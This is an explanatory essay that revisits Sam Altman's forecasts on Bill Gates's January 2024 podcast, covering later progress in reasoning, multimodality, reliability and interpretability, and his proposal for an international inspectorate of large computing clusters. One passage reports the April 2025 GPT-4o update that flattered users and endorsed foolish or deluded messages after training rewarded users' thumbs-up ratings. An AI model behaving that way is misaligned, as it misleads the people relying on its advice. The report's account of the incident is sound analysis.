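# Sam Altman on Bill Gates's podcast in January 2024: his forecasts for AI and what followed

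## The conversation and its setting

On 11 January 2024, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates released a 33-minute conversation with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It was an episode of *Unconfuse Me*, a podcast in which Gates asks people to explain subjects he wants to understand better. Altman talked about what he expected AI systems to do within two years, how an international body might inspect the largest of them, and what people would do with their lives if machines took over most of the work. Both men made predictions, and a good part of them can now be checked.

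*Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* was about six months old when Altman appeared in January 2024. Metacast lists its first episode in July 2023, on Alzheimer's disease, with the actor Seth Rogen and the filmmaker Lauren Miller Rogen. Before Altman, Gates had talked about AI with Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi, according to the Gates Notes listing. The format is friendly, and Gates asks guests to bring a favourite record. Altman brought Max Richter's reworking of Vivaldi, which he used to play while he was starting OpenAI.

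### When they spoke

The episode came out in January 2024, but Gates recorded the conversation before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, as Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024) confirmed. Altman got his job back five days after his dismissal, following employee protests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, a report on a 2026 trial. Gates then phoned him and put the short call at the start of the episode, the only part recorded after the dismissal. In that call, Altman describes the affair as "a real moment of growing up for us".

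Wallstreetcn's *比尔·盖茨对话OpenAI Altman* includes a full English transcript after the Chinese translation. The transcript gives no recording date, but Altman mentions that OpenAI has "launched images and audio", features that ChatGPT gained from late September 2023. The two men could have met at any point in the roughly eight weeks that followed. The "next two years" that Gates asked about therefore ended in autumn 2025, or in January 2026 if counted from the podcast's release. The choice of end date matters only for products released between the two.

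### What each man had at stake

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put in $1 billion in 2019 and a total of about $13 billion by early 2023. Its planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, a figure that later came out in court (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*, 2026). In the month of the podcast, The Economist (2024) put Microsoft's reported stake at 49%.

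Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020 but continued to advise its chief executive, Satya Nadella, on AI strategy, according to Quartz's summary of a 2024 Business Insider investigation. Executives credited Gates with brokering Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and one source described him and Altman as "good friends". Both men praise the partnership warmly on the podcast, but Gates does not mention that he was still advising Microsoft.

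Gates had not always liked the deal. Nadella recalled that Gates told him in 2019, "you're going to burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*). Microsoft went ahead partly out of fear of Google. In an email that year to Nadella and Gates, which Fortune (2024) quoted, the company's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella's recollection doesn't fit neatly with Business Insider's account of Gates as a broker of the deal. Nadella's account is first-hand, while Business Insider's relies on anonymous executives, but they could both be true, since Gates could have introduced the two companies and still expected Microsoft to lose its money.

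Altman's interest is more obvious. His company needed enormous sums for research long before it would have any revenue, and he says on the podcast that Silicon Valley's investors would not have provided them. A forecast of fast progress from someone in that position is also a pitch to investors. But he had seen unreleased work that outsiders had not, so his forecasts are still worth considering.

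### The technology in late 2023

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and builds an answer one token at a time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute has generally produced better models, and researchers have fitted curves to this relationship. A company can use these curves, called "scaling laws", to estimate how much better a model will be at predicting text before training it.

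OpenAI's best model at the time was GPT-4, released in March 2023. Subscribers paid $20 a month for what Altman called "a lot" of access to it. By his count, OpenAI had about 500 employees, which Gates thought tiny. The company had two products and had taken four and a half years to launch the first.

The company's declared goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and Gates's March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun* describes AGI as software "capable of learning any task or subject". That definition concerns learning rather than performance, and a system could meet either standard without meeting the other. Neither man defines the term on the podcast.

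Neither man claimed to know how GPT-4 worked internally. Gates pointed out that engineers can see every number in a model and watch it multiply them, but can't say where its knowledge of Shakespeare is stored. Altman answered that the brain poses much the same problem, but that researchers can "perfectly x-ray" a model, while nobody can slice up a living brain to look. So far, he said, they understood little of what they saw in the models.

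### A sceptic and a believer

Gates opened by admitting that he had been "very skeptical" and had not expected ChatGPT to get so good. According to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*, he had been skeptical because he thought OpenAI's method would not scale up without explicit symbolic logic (rules and facts that programmers write directly into a system), but he told Forbes in February 2023 that the company had changed his mind.

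A private demonstration did much to persuade Gates. He had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016, and in mid-2022 he challenged them to train a model to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for college credit, without training it on the particular questions. He chose biology because he thought the exam tested critical thinking as well as recall. He expected this to take two or three years. That September he watched the model get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and then write answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave it a 5, the top mark. This is Gates's own account, and a model trained on a great many textbooks has an advantage on an exam in a widely taught subject. But Gates had picked the test himself, and the model passed it much sooner than he had expected.

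Altman said on the podcast that when OpenAI promised Gates a demonstration, "we hadn't trained the model, but we were pretty confident." He was probably referring to the biology exam, in which case the scaling laws had given OpenAI grounds for confidence that Gates lacked. Those laws describe what has worked but don't explain why. Altman acknowledged this, saying that the results came first and the understanding followed.

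In October 2023, within weeks of the recording, Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. He named Altman among the people who disagreed, and he allowed that he might be wrong. The headline of Das (2023), *ChatGPT, Generative AI have peaked, OpenAI’s GPT-5 won’t be much better*, stated the plateau as fact. In 2025, when many users found GPT-5 disappointing, Gamepressure's *Bill Gates already said 2 years ago that ChatGPT-5 wouldn't be a* treated his remark as a prediction that had come true, though disappointment with one release is weak evidence of a plateau.

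On the podcast, Gates says nearly the reverse of that claim, that AI "could improve very rapidly, and there's kind of no upper bound." Perhaps he meant that the existing approach was reaching its limits while the field as a whole was not. That would be coherent, but he never says so, and Altman does not ask.

Altman expected the technology to stay on "a very steep improvement curve" for at least another five or ten years, and he added, "These are the stupidest the models will ever be." People have quoted the second remark far more than the first, but it claims much less. A company can keep its old models, so the best one available should never get worse, and the remark would hold true even if progress nearly stopped. It does contradict one reader on the technology forum Slashdot, who predicted that models would deteriorate through "model collapse", the damage that can follow when developers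 train new models on the output of old ones. The steep curve is the more substantial forecast, and its five-year version runs until late 2028.

### What can be checked

The rest of the conversation mixes predictions with a deadline, predictions without one, and a policy proposal, often in a single answer. The table measures each deadline from the date of the recording.

| Claim | Speaker | Due | What would settle it |
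|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, images, video, reasoning, reliability and personalisation will be the main areas of progress | Altman | Autumn 2025 | Whether the advances came; he named areas, not levels |
| Researchers will understand how models represent what they know | Gates; Altman agreed | Late 2028 | Hard to say, since neither man defined "understand" |
| Improvement will stay very steep | Altman | Late 2028 to late 2033 | Test results across the whole period |
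| The chance of AI that makes human work such as malaria eradication unnecessary is "not zero" | Gates | Late 2043 | Nothing; every outcome fits |
| AI will start and run a company, or discover new physics | Altman | "Someday" | One clear case would confirm it; no delay can refute it |
| The cost of intelligence will fall close to zero | Altman | None | Prices, which can show only the direction |
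| An international agency should inspect the largest computing clusters | Altman | None (a proposal) | Whether governments adopt it, and whether it would work |

The deadlines are less firm than they look. Gates expected researchers to understand the inside of a model within five years, and Altman replied "a hundred percent", but according to The Decoder, Gates allowed a decade in his Handelsblatt interview. Gates, not Altman, brought up the two-year timeframe, and Altman answered loosely, saying video would come "eventually".

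Gates said he would love AI to help people be less polarised and go to war less, and Altman believed it would "surprise us on the upside there". Neither man said how, so this hope is too vague to include even in the table.

### How people took it

Most of the coverage was friendly, and some of it was careless. Axios, which had the episode first, led with Gates's surprise at ChatGPT. It also reported that Altman expected systems with 100,000 or a million times GPT-4's computing power. In the transcript, he mentions systems of that size as ones a global regulator might watch, and he calls them "still hypothetical". Windows Central titled its article *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Bill Gates talk about GPT-5, AGI superintelligence*, though neither man mentions GPT-5 or superintelligence by name.

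Readers had mixed responses under Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*. Some defended GPT-4 from experience, including one who had found it "invaluable" as a critic in probate law work. Others thought the conversation was empty, and one called it "typical investor fodder". Another believed Gates had invested in Altman's company and wanted a journalist who would not "just lob softballs" to do the interview instead. The investor was Microsoft, not Gates himself, but the concern about the relationship was reasonable.

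The complaint is about half right, because Gates pressed Altman on regulation but not on his dismissal. He asked what rules Altman wanted and argued that any attempt to slow AI down would be hard to enforce, and Altman responded with a narrower, more concrete proposal. Gates asked only how Altman and the team were doing after the dismissal, and he told listeners that the conversation would not cover it. He had plenty to ask about, as testimony at the 2026 trial later showed. Ilya Sutskever, one of the board members who had removed Altman, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year beforehand. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

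## Speech, video, reasoning and personal data: the two-year forecast

Altman forecast progress over the next two years in speech, images, "eventually video", reasoning, reliability and personalisation, and he thought reasoning was "maybe" the most important. By January 2026 OpenAI had released something in each area, though some of it worked much better than the rest.

### Speech, images and video

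ChatGPT could already talk when the two men met, but it needed three programs. One turned the user's speech into text, GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. GPT-4 never received the speaker's tone of voice, and users waited about five seconds for an answer. In May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a multimodal model, meaning one that takes in or produces speech, images or video as well as text. OpenAI had trained this single model on text, images and sound together, and it could reply to speech in about a third of a second. Subscribers got the new voice that September and could show ChatGPT live video from December. In March 2025 GPT-4o began making pictures inside the chat.

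OpenAI showed its video generator, Sora, in February 2024, a month after the podcast came out and sooner than Altman's "eventually" suggested. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) likened that first version to GPT-1, the company's earliest language model. Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025 with dialogue and sound effects that matched the picture, so Altman's forecast came true about when he had predicted.

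OpenAI cancelled Sora in March 2026 because it used too much computing power, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026). Sora has been unavailable since 26 April. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* described the closure as part of broader cuts to "side projects" that tied up servers, while Google and xAI kept developing their video models. The title suggests that OpenAI may bring Sora back. Altman was right that the technology would work and that people wanted it, but he said nothing about whether OpenAI could spare the computing power to offer it.

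Models are still surprisingly poor at looking at pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the figure shows where the remaining errors lie, not how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph.

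Other tests from the same autumn had similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short questions on skills such as reading text in images and following moving objects, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people do easily. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compared models answering directly with the same models working as agents, which can take many steps and use tools. On 387 tasks, working as an agent reduced misidentifications of people or objects from 181 to 147. Errors in which a model took two things that overlap in a flat picture to be lined up in space fell only from 102 to 101, because more reasoning mostly builds on the mistake once a model has misread the picture.

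### Reasoning

Altman said GPT-4 could reason "in only extremely limited ways", and he and Gates discussed one reason, which is that a language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, whether the token is "The" or part of the crucial step of a proof. The model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers and multiplying them by stored weights at every layer. Altman wanted "adaptive compute", which means spending more computation on harder questions, and he said better reasoning would need at least that.

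OpenAI found a simple way to give hard problems more computation without changing the model's stack of layers. The model writes more tokens before it answers, and each token still takes about the same amount of computation. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24. A model that answers immediately has to determine the first digit in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the two add up to 408, it makes dozens of passes, and each one can use the results of those before it.

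Users had already discovered that GPT-4 did better if they told it to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the company's first reasoning model, trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. A model can learn this way to check a result, drop an approach that isn't working and try another. OpenAI did not publish the full method. *o1 a technical primer* weighed four hypotheses about it and concluded that o1 uses no separate search program and learned to search by writing out its attempts. The primer calls this the simplest way to build search into a language model. Within months of o1's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched it with its own model, also using reinforcement learning.

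The effect on mathematics was large. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average on the 2024 AIME, a contest for the best American high-school mathematicians, and o1 solved 74% with one try at each. Those are the company's own figures, and contest problems with short, checkable answers suit this kind of training. o1 did much less well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed so that memorised knowledge would be little help. In *OpenAI o1 results*, ARC Prize called its scores "only modest" and asked what explained the gap.

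That gap has mostly closed. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. ARC-AGI-3, which dates from March 2026, tests models on small games without telling them the rules or the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September, in a run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

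GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% because of OpenAI's harness, the software that shows the model each game, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the harness kept its previous reasoning and compressed the record when it grew too long. The model still deserves credit, since a harness that stores its notes can't solve a puzzle, and a person playing the same game would remember what she had tried. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far. But a score from a company's own harness shouldn't be ranked beside scores from the standard one.

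Models also got better at answering expert-level questions. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and its organisers threw out any that a leading model could already answer. GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the exam came out in early 2025, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools. The filtering made the early scores artificially low, but it can't explain the later score.

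### The problem that deserved a lot of compute

Gates gave "Do the Riemann hypothesis" as an example of a hard request. Altman replied, "That deserves a lot of compute," and Gates pointed out that GPT-4 would use the same amount on it as on saying "The".

Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. His hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, all the zeros of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This matters because, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis sets the tightest possible limit on the gap between the actual number of primes below a given size and the number mathematicians expect.

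On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. He released it without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had recently predicted that people and AI together might settle the question by 2050.

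Mathematicians could check the proof quickly without following its argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists what they had to establish: that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, that the code runs, that it proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records one such check. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checking program found no errors. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after its release.

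The Riemann hypothesis has been proved, but as of early December nobody has written a complete explanation that a mathematician could read from start to finish. Alpöge first put the written-out proof at more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that this was a joke; the real figure is about 60,000. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and that version also passed its checks. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, reduced the argument to a short derivation but left one of the necessary bounds unproved.

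The proof came about a year after Altman's two-year forecast period ended, and he never forecast it. It took a lot of compute, as he said it should, but also a specialist, Alpöge, who spent months on it with Claude. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the early work, and Claude did much of the technical work near the end. Torres contrasts the proof with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt.

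### One good answer in 10,000

Altman's remark about reliability was the most precise thing he said about GPT-4. Ask it most questions 10,000 times, he said, and one of the answers "is probably pretty good", but the model can't always tell which. The arithmetic is easy to check. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then the chance of at least one success in n tries is

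1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, the chance of at least one good answer is about 63%, a fair match for "probably". Getting to 95% would take about 30,000 tries. Altman surely didn't mean the number literally, since GPT-4 answered plenty of questions well the first time. For some questions p is zero, so no number of tries would help.

His remark raises two problems, producing a good answer and recognising it among the bad ones. Brown and colleagues studied them separately in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They drew up to 10,000 answers per question from Meta's Llama 3 models on mathematics problems, and for more than 95% of the problems at least one answer was right. Picking out the right answer was harder, because taking the most common answer, or using another model to score the answers, stopped helping much after a few hundred tries. Programming was easier because tests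 could be used to check the answers. On a set of real software bugs, one model's success rate rose from 15.9% with a single try to 56% with 250.

o1 showed the same pattern at a higher level. On the AIME problems, where it got 74% with one try, it reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring program chose among 1,000. So the right answer must have been among the 1,000 at least 93% of the time, and o1 was missing many problems that it was able to solve. Lean removes the recognition problem altogether for mathematics, because it rejects any proof with a gap in it. That is a large part of why Alpöge could trust 17 million lines that he hadn't read. Most questions people put to a chatbot have no such checker.

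For those, it matters how consistently a model is right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues repeatedly tested models on groups of four questions, each containing one question and three close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a group counted only if the model answered all four questions correctly in every run, their average fell to 85.8%. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Some smaller, faster models did far worse. One scored only 18.6%, though it got nearly every question right at least once. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, has only a 61% chance of answering sixteen questions without a mistake.

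The other half of Altman's complaint, that GPT-4 "doesn't always know which one", is still fair for some of the best models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer. Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the firm counts how often it guessed instead of declining. In autumn 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of them and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%. For two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, the figures were 11% and 4%. This rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, and a model could get a low one by declining often. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed the most of these four models, even though it was the most consistent on easy questions. Google's results suggest that developers can reduce guessing, so OpenAI's high figure may partly reflect a choice about how willing its model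 should be to answer.

### Personal data and flattery

"People want very different things out of GPT-4," Altman said, and he promised different styles and sets of assumptions. He also wanted the model to use information about a user, including their email, their calendar and "how you like appointments booked" (Wallstreetcn). Part of this already existed, as ChatGPT had let users write standing instructions about themselves since July 2023.

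The rest arrived in pieces, mostly on time:

- **Memory.** OpenAI began testing it in February 2024, so that ChatGPT could carry facts about a user from one chat to the next. In April 2025 it extended this to the whole history of a user's chats.
- **Email and calendar.** ChatGPT could search a subscriber's Gmail and Google Calendar from mid-2025. That September OpenAI added Pulse, a daily briefing that can draw on both.
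- **Style.** Users could choose from a few ready-made personalities from August 2025, including a cynic and a nerd.

Altman's forecast about personal data was the easiest to get right, because OpenAI decides what goes into ChatGPT and connecting a model to a calendar takes ordinary engineering. In 2023, no company could be sure of making a model reason well.

A model that adapts to its user can adapt too far. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon found that it flattered them, praising foolish business plans and endorsing angry or deluded messages. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It later said that it had given new weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the checks on flattery. It added that memory could make the problem worse in some cases. Tests before release and a trial with a small group of users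 had looked good, although some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

This is another case of the recognition problem. The thumbs-up was meant to identify good answers, but users gave it to answers they liked. The difference hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a wrong answer is wrong however pleasant it is. But when someone asks whether to quit a job, the answer they like can be very different from a good one, and a model that knows a lot about them has more it can use to flatter them. Altman presented personalisation as simply giving people what they want, and neither he nor Gates suggested that this could be bad for them.

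### Looking inside the models

Gates predicted that researchers would understand how models work internally within five years, and he expected this to make training more efficient and models more accurate. Altman added that the little researchers already understood had been "very helpful".

Researchers have since gone some way towards answering Gates's question about where a model stores its knowledge of Shakespeare. In May 2024 Anthropic identified millions of patterns of activity inside one of its Claude models, many of which matched a recognisable idea. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In March 2025 the company traced some of the steps another Claude model took to reach its answers, and found that it selected a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it. But the tracing gave satisfying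 results on only about a quarter of the prompts Anthropic tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

Specialists disagree about how far this approach can go. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, which had gone more slowly than it hoped, to partial methods that help with practical safety problems. A month later MIT Technology Review named the field one of its ten breakthrough technologies for 2026. Both judgements are reasonable, since tools that find one concept or explain one answer can be very useful even when no one can fully explain the model. Gates's forecast looks likely to come true only if "understand" means partial understanding.

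Altman wanted to understand how a model's weights encode what it has learned because he expected better models to follow from that understanding. That reason is now somewhat weaker, because OpenAI improved its reasoning models by rewarding good answers and letting the models write for longer, and neither step required that understanding.

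## An international inspectorate for the largest AI systems

When Gates asked what kind of regulation AI needed, Altman proposed a global agency for "future extraordinarily powerful systems", meaning ones with 100,000 or a million times GPT-4's computing power. He gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes and promotes nuclear safety. He would leave copyright and rules on what a model may output to individual countries.

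When Gates objected, Altman gave a more specific proposal. Companies could do what they liked, but anyone with a computing cluster (a large group of chips working together) above a very high threshold would have to accept "the equivalent of international weapons inspectors". He guessed that this would cover "maybe five in the world". The inspectors would audit the model in each cluster, and the model would have to pass tests during training and before deployment. Altman didn't say who would write the tests or what would happen to a company that failed one. He also said that much smaller systems would still go wrong, sometimes "pretty badly wrong".

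### Where the idea came from

Altman had published a version of this a few months earlier in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023). He and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than AGI. The agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies could deploy a model. Developers below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The three men expected regulation to develop in stages, with companies adopting some of the rules voluntarily before individual countries imposed them. Quartz reported that Altman also called that month for an agency to license the development of large models.

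Altman had dropped two parts of the May statement by the time he met Gates. The statement had said the threshold could be a level of capability or an amount of resources such as compute, but on the podcast he mentioned only compute. It had also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capabilities. Altman now thought that asking for such a deliberate slowdown would be "really hard".

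Altman told Gates that he hadn't been sure an inspectorate was possible until his 2023 world tour, when he talked to heads of state and found "almost universal support" (Wallstreetcn). This is weak evidence, because a head of state loses nothing by agreeing with a visitor, whereas letting foreign inspectors into the country's data centres is difficult. Altman named none of the leaders, so listeners can't tell whether he had spoken to those whose consent would matter most.

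### What the IAEA can and cannot do

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has two main jobs. It helps countries use nuclear technology safely, mostly through advice and voluntary standards, and it checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium and let inspectors verify the figures. The inspectors weigh material, take samples, and install cameras and seals to detect whether any is missing. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

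The agency can't force its way into a site or punish anyone. If a country breaks the rules, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Those five (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) are also the countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections only voluntarily, at sites they offer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined but expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

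An agency modeled closely on the IAEA would work badly for AI because the United States and China, which lead in AI, are among the countries that nuclear inspectors can visit only by invitation. The agency Altman proposed would need more authority over the great powers than the IAEA has ever had.

The inspectors would also have a harder job. Plutonium is difficult to make and leaves traces, but anyone with access to a model can copy it onto a few drives. An inspector can count the chips in a building and read the electricity meter, but neither would show what the chips were computing. The inspectors would need the company's records or a way to monitor the computing itself to find that out.

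### Gates's objection

Gates thought nuclear regulation worked because nearly everyone "on the civilian side, wants to share safety practices". The history of nuclear power supports him. Germany shut eight of its reactors within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, so the owner of a German power station had good reason to want Japanese ones to be safe. Weapons create the opposite incentive, because a country gains most when its rivals hold back and it does not. Gates feared that the most powerful AI would be more like weapons, and pointed out that people were already citing competition with China as a reason not to slow down.

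Gates said that to stop the whole world from doing something dangerous, "you'd almost want global government". He was describing the difficulty, though Fox Business reported the remark as a suggestion. He went straight on to climate change and terrorism, on which governments already struggle to cooperate, and asked whether any slowdown would be hard to enforce.

Altman agreed that it would be, and proposed inspection instead. This would require less of governments, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because it would still slow down some developers, though only those whose models fail. A test before deployment is useful only if a model can fail it, and a company whose model fails has to wait while competitors outside the system continue. Inspectors would also see trade secrets, and perhaps military ones.

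Gates slightly overstates the contrast, however. IAEA inspections are a form of weapons control, and about 180 countries without nuclear weapons accept them, partly because their neighbours do and partly because the treaty promises them help with nuclear power. Governments might also come to fear losing control of an AI system much as they fear a reactor accident, since the country that built it could be the first to suffer. But the same cluster can produce a dangerous model and a military advantage, and a government that wants the advantage will be reluctant to let inspectors in. Gates's objection is therefore strongest for the few countries that could build such a cluster.

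### Which systems would qualify

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a system trained with 100,000 times as much would use about 2 × 10^30.

Nobody is close to the 2 × 10^30 operations that would bring a system under Altman's proposed agency. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than five times GPT-4's compute, and the agency's threshold is at least 20,000 times higher. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second but achieving 40% of that in practice, would reach 10^26 operations in about a month and 2 × 10^30 in about 1,600 years.

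Meanwhile, developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a model needs C operations today, an equally capable one will need this many after t years:

C / 6^t

At a sixfold yearly gain, the compute needed for a given system falls by a factor of 216 in three years. A system that would have needed 2 × 10^30 operations with the methods of late 2023 would need about 9 × 10^27 by late 2026, less than half a percent of the threshold. By about 2030 it would need no more compute than GPT-4 did, and a company could build the kind of system Altman was worried about without being inspected. The sixfold figure is an average and may not hold over such a large range, but even a fourfold yearly gain would delay that point by only about two years.

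Lawmakers already face this problem. California's SB 53, which OpenAI supported, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25, which GPT-4 had already passed in 2023.

Inspecting clusters rather than models avoids some of these problems. If "maybe five in the world" means the five largest, the threshold for inspection rises automatically as companies build bigger ones. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the companies with the biggest clusters will probably be the first to reach any dangerous capability.

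A threshold fixed in chips or megawatts would become outdated as quickly as one fixed in operations, because the cluster needed to train a given model in a given time would shrink to a sixth of its size each year. A company could also stay below the threshold by using half as many chips for twice as long. Even a rule for the five largest clusters would catch only the first developers to build a dangerous system, since at the sixfold rate others could build it within two years using a thirty-sixth of the compute.

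OpenAI has since gone back to thresholds based on capability. In November 2026 it suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses much of what models gain from reasoning. A model that improves by thinking for longer might therefore cross no threshold. OpenAI also took its figures from its private code, so an inspectorate would need a new test that outsiders could run.

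### What Altman has asked for since

Altman has kept returning to the idea of an international body, but he has changed his mind about whether companies should need permission to release a model. In May 2024 he compared the oversight he wanted to safety testing for aircraft, and he preferred an agency to detailed laws because he thought they would soon be out of date. A year later he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". That is hard to reconcile with the licensing agency he had wanted in 2023 or the tests he had described to Gates. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he again said that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI.

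In July 2026, he added a reason for countries to join. Writing in the Financial Times, he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and give access to AI to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This resembles the nuclear bargain, in which countries accept inspection and get help with civilian technology. The proposal answers Gates better than Altman did on the podcast, because it offers governments something in return. China would gain much less, since it has strong models of its own. Gizmodo asked in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) whether Beijing would trust Washington to define the rules.

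OpenAI published more detailed plans that September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called for compulsory national safety rules for the few laboratories building the most capable systems, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Twelve days later the company proposed international standards that would build on existing national AI safety institutes. The standards could cover how much of a company's AI research is automated, when people must review that research, and how companies should report incidents.

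These international standards would be much weaker than Altman's inspectorate. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wrote that they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. The company compared them with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority. A government could join without letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, which makes both agreement and cheating easier.

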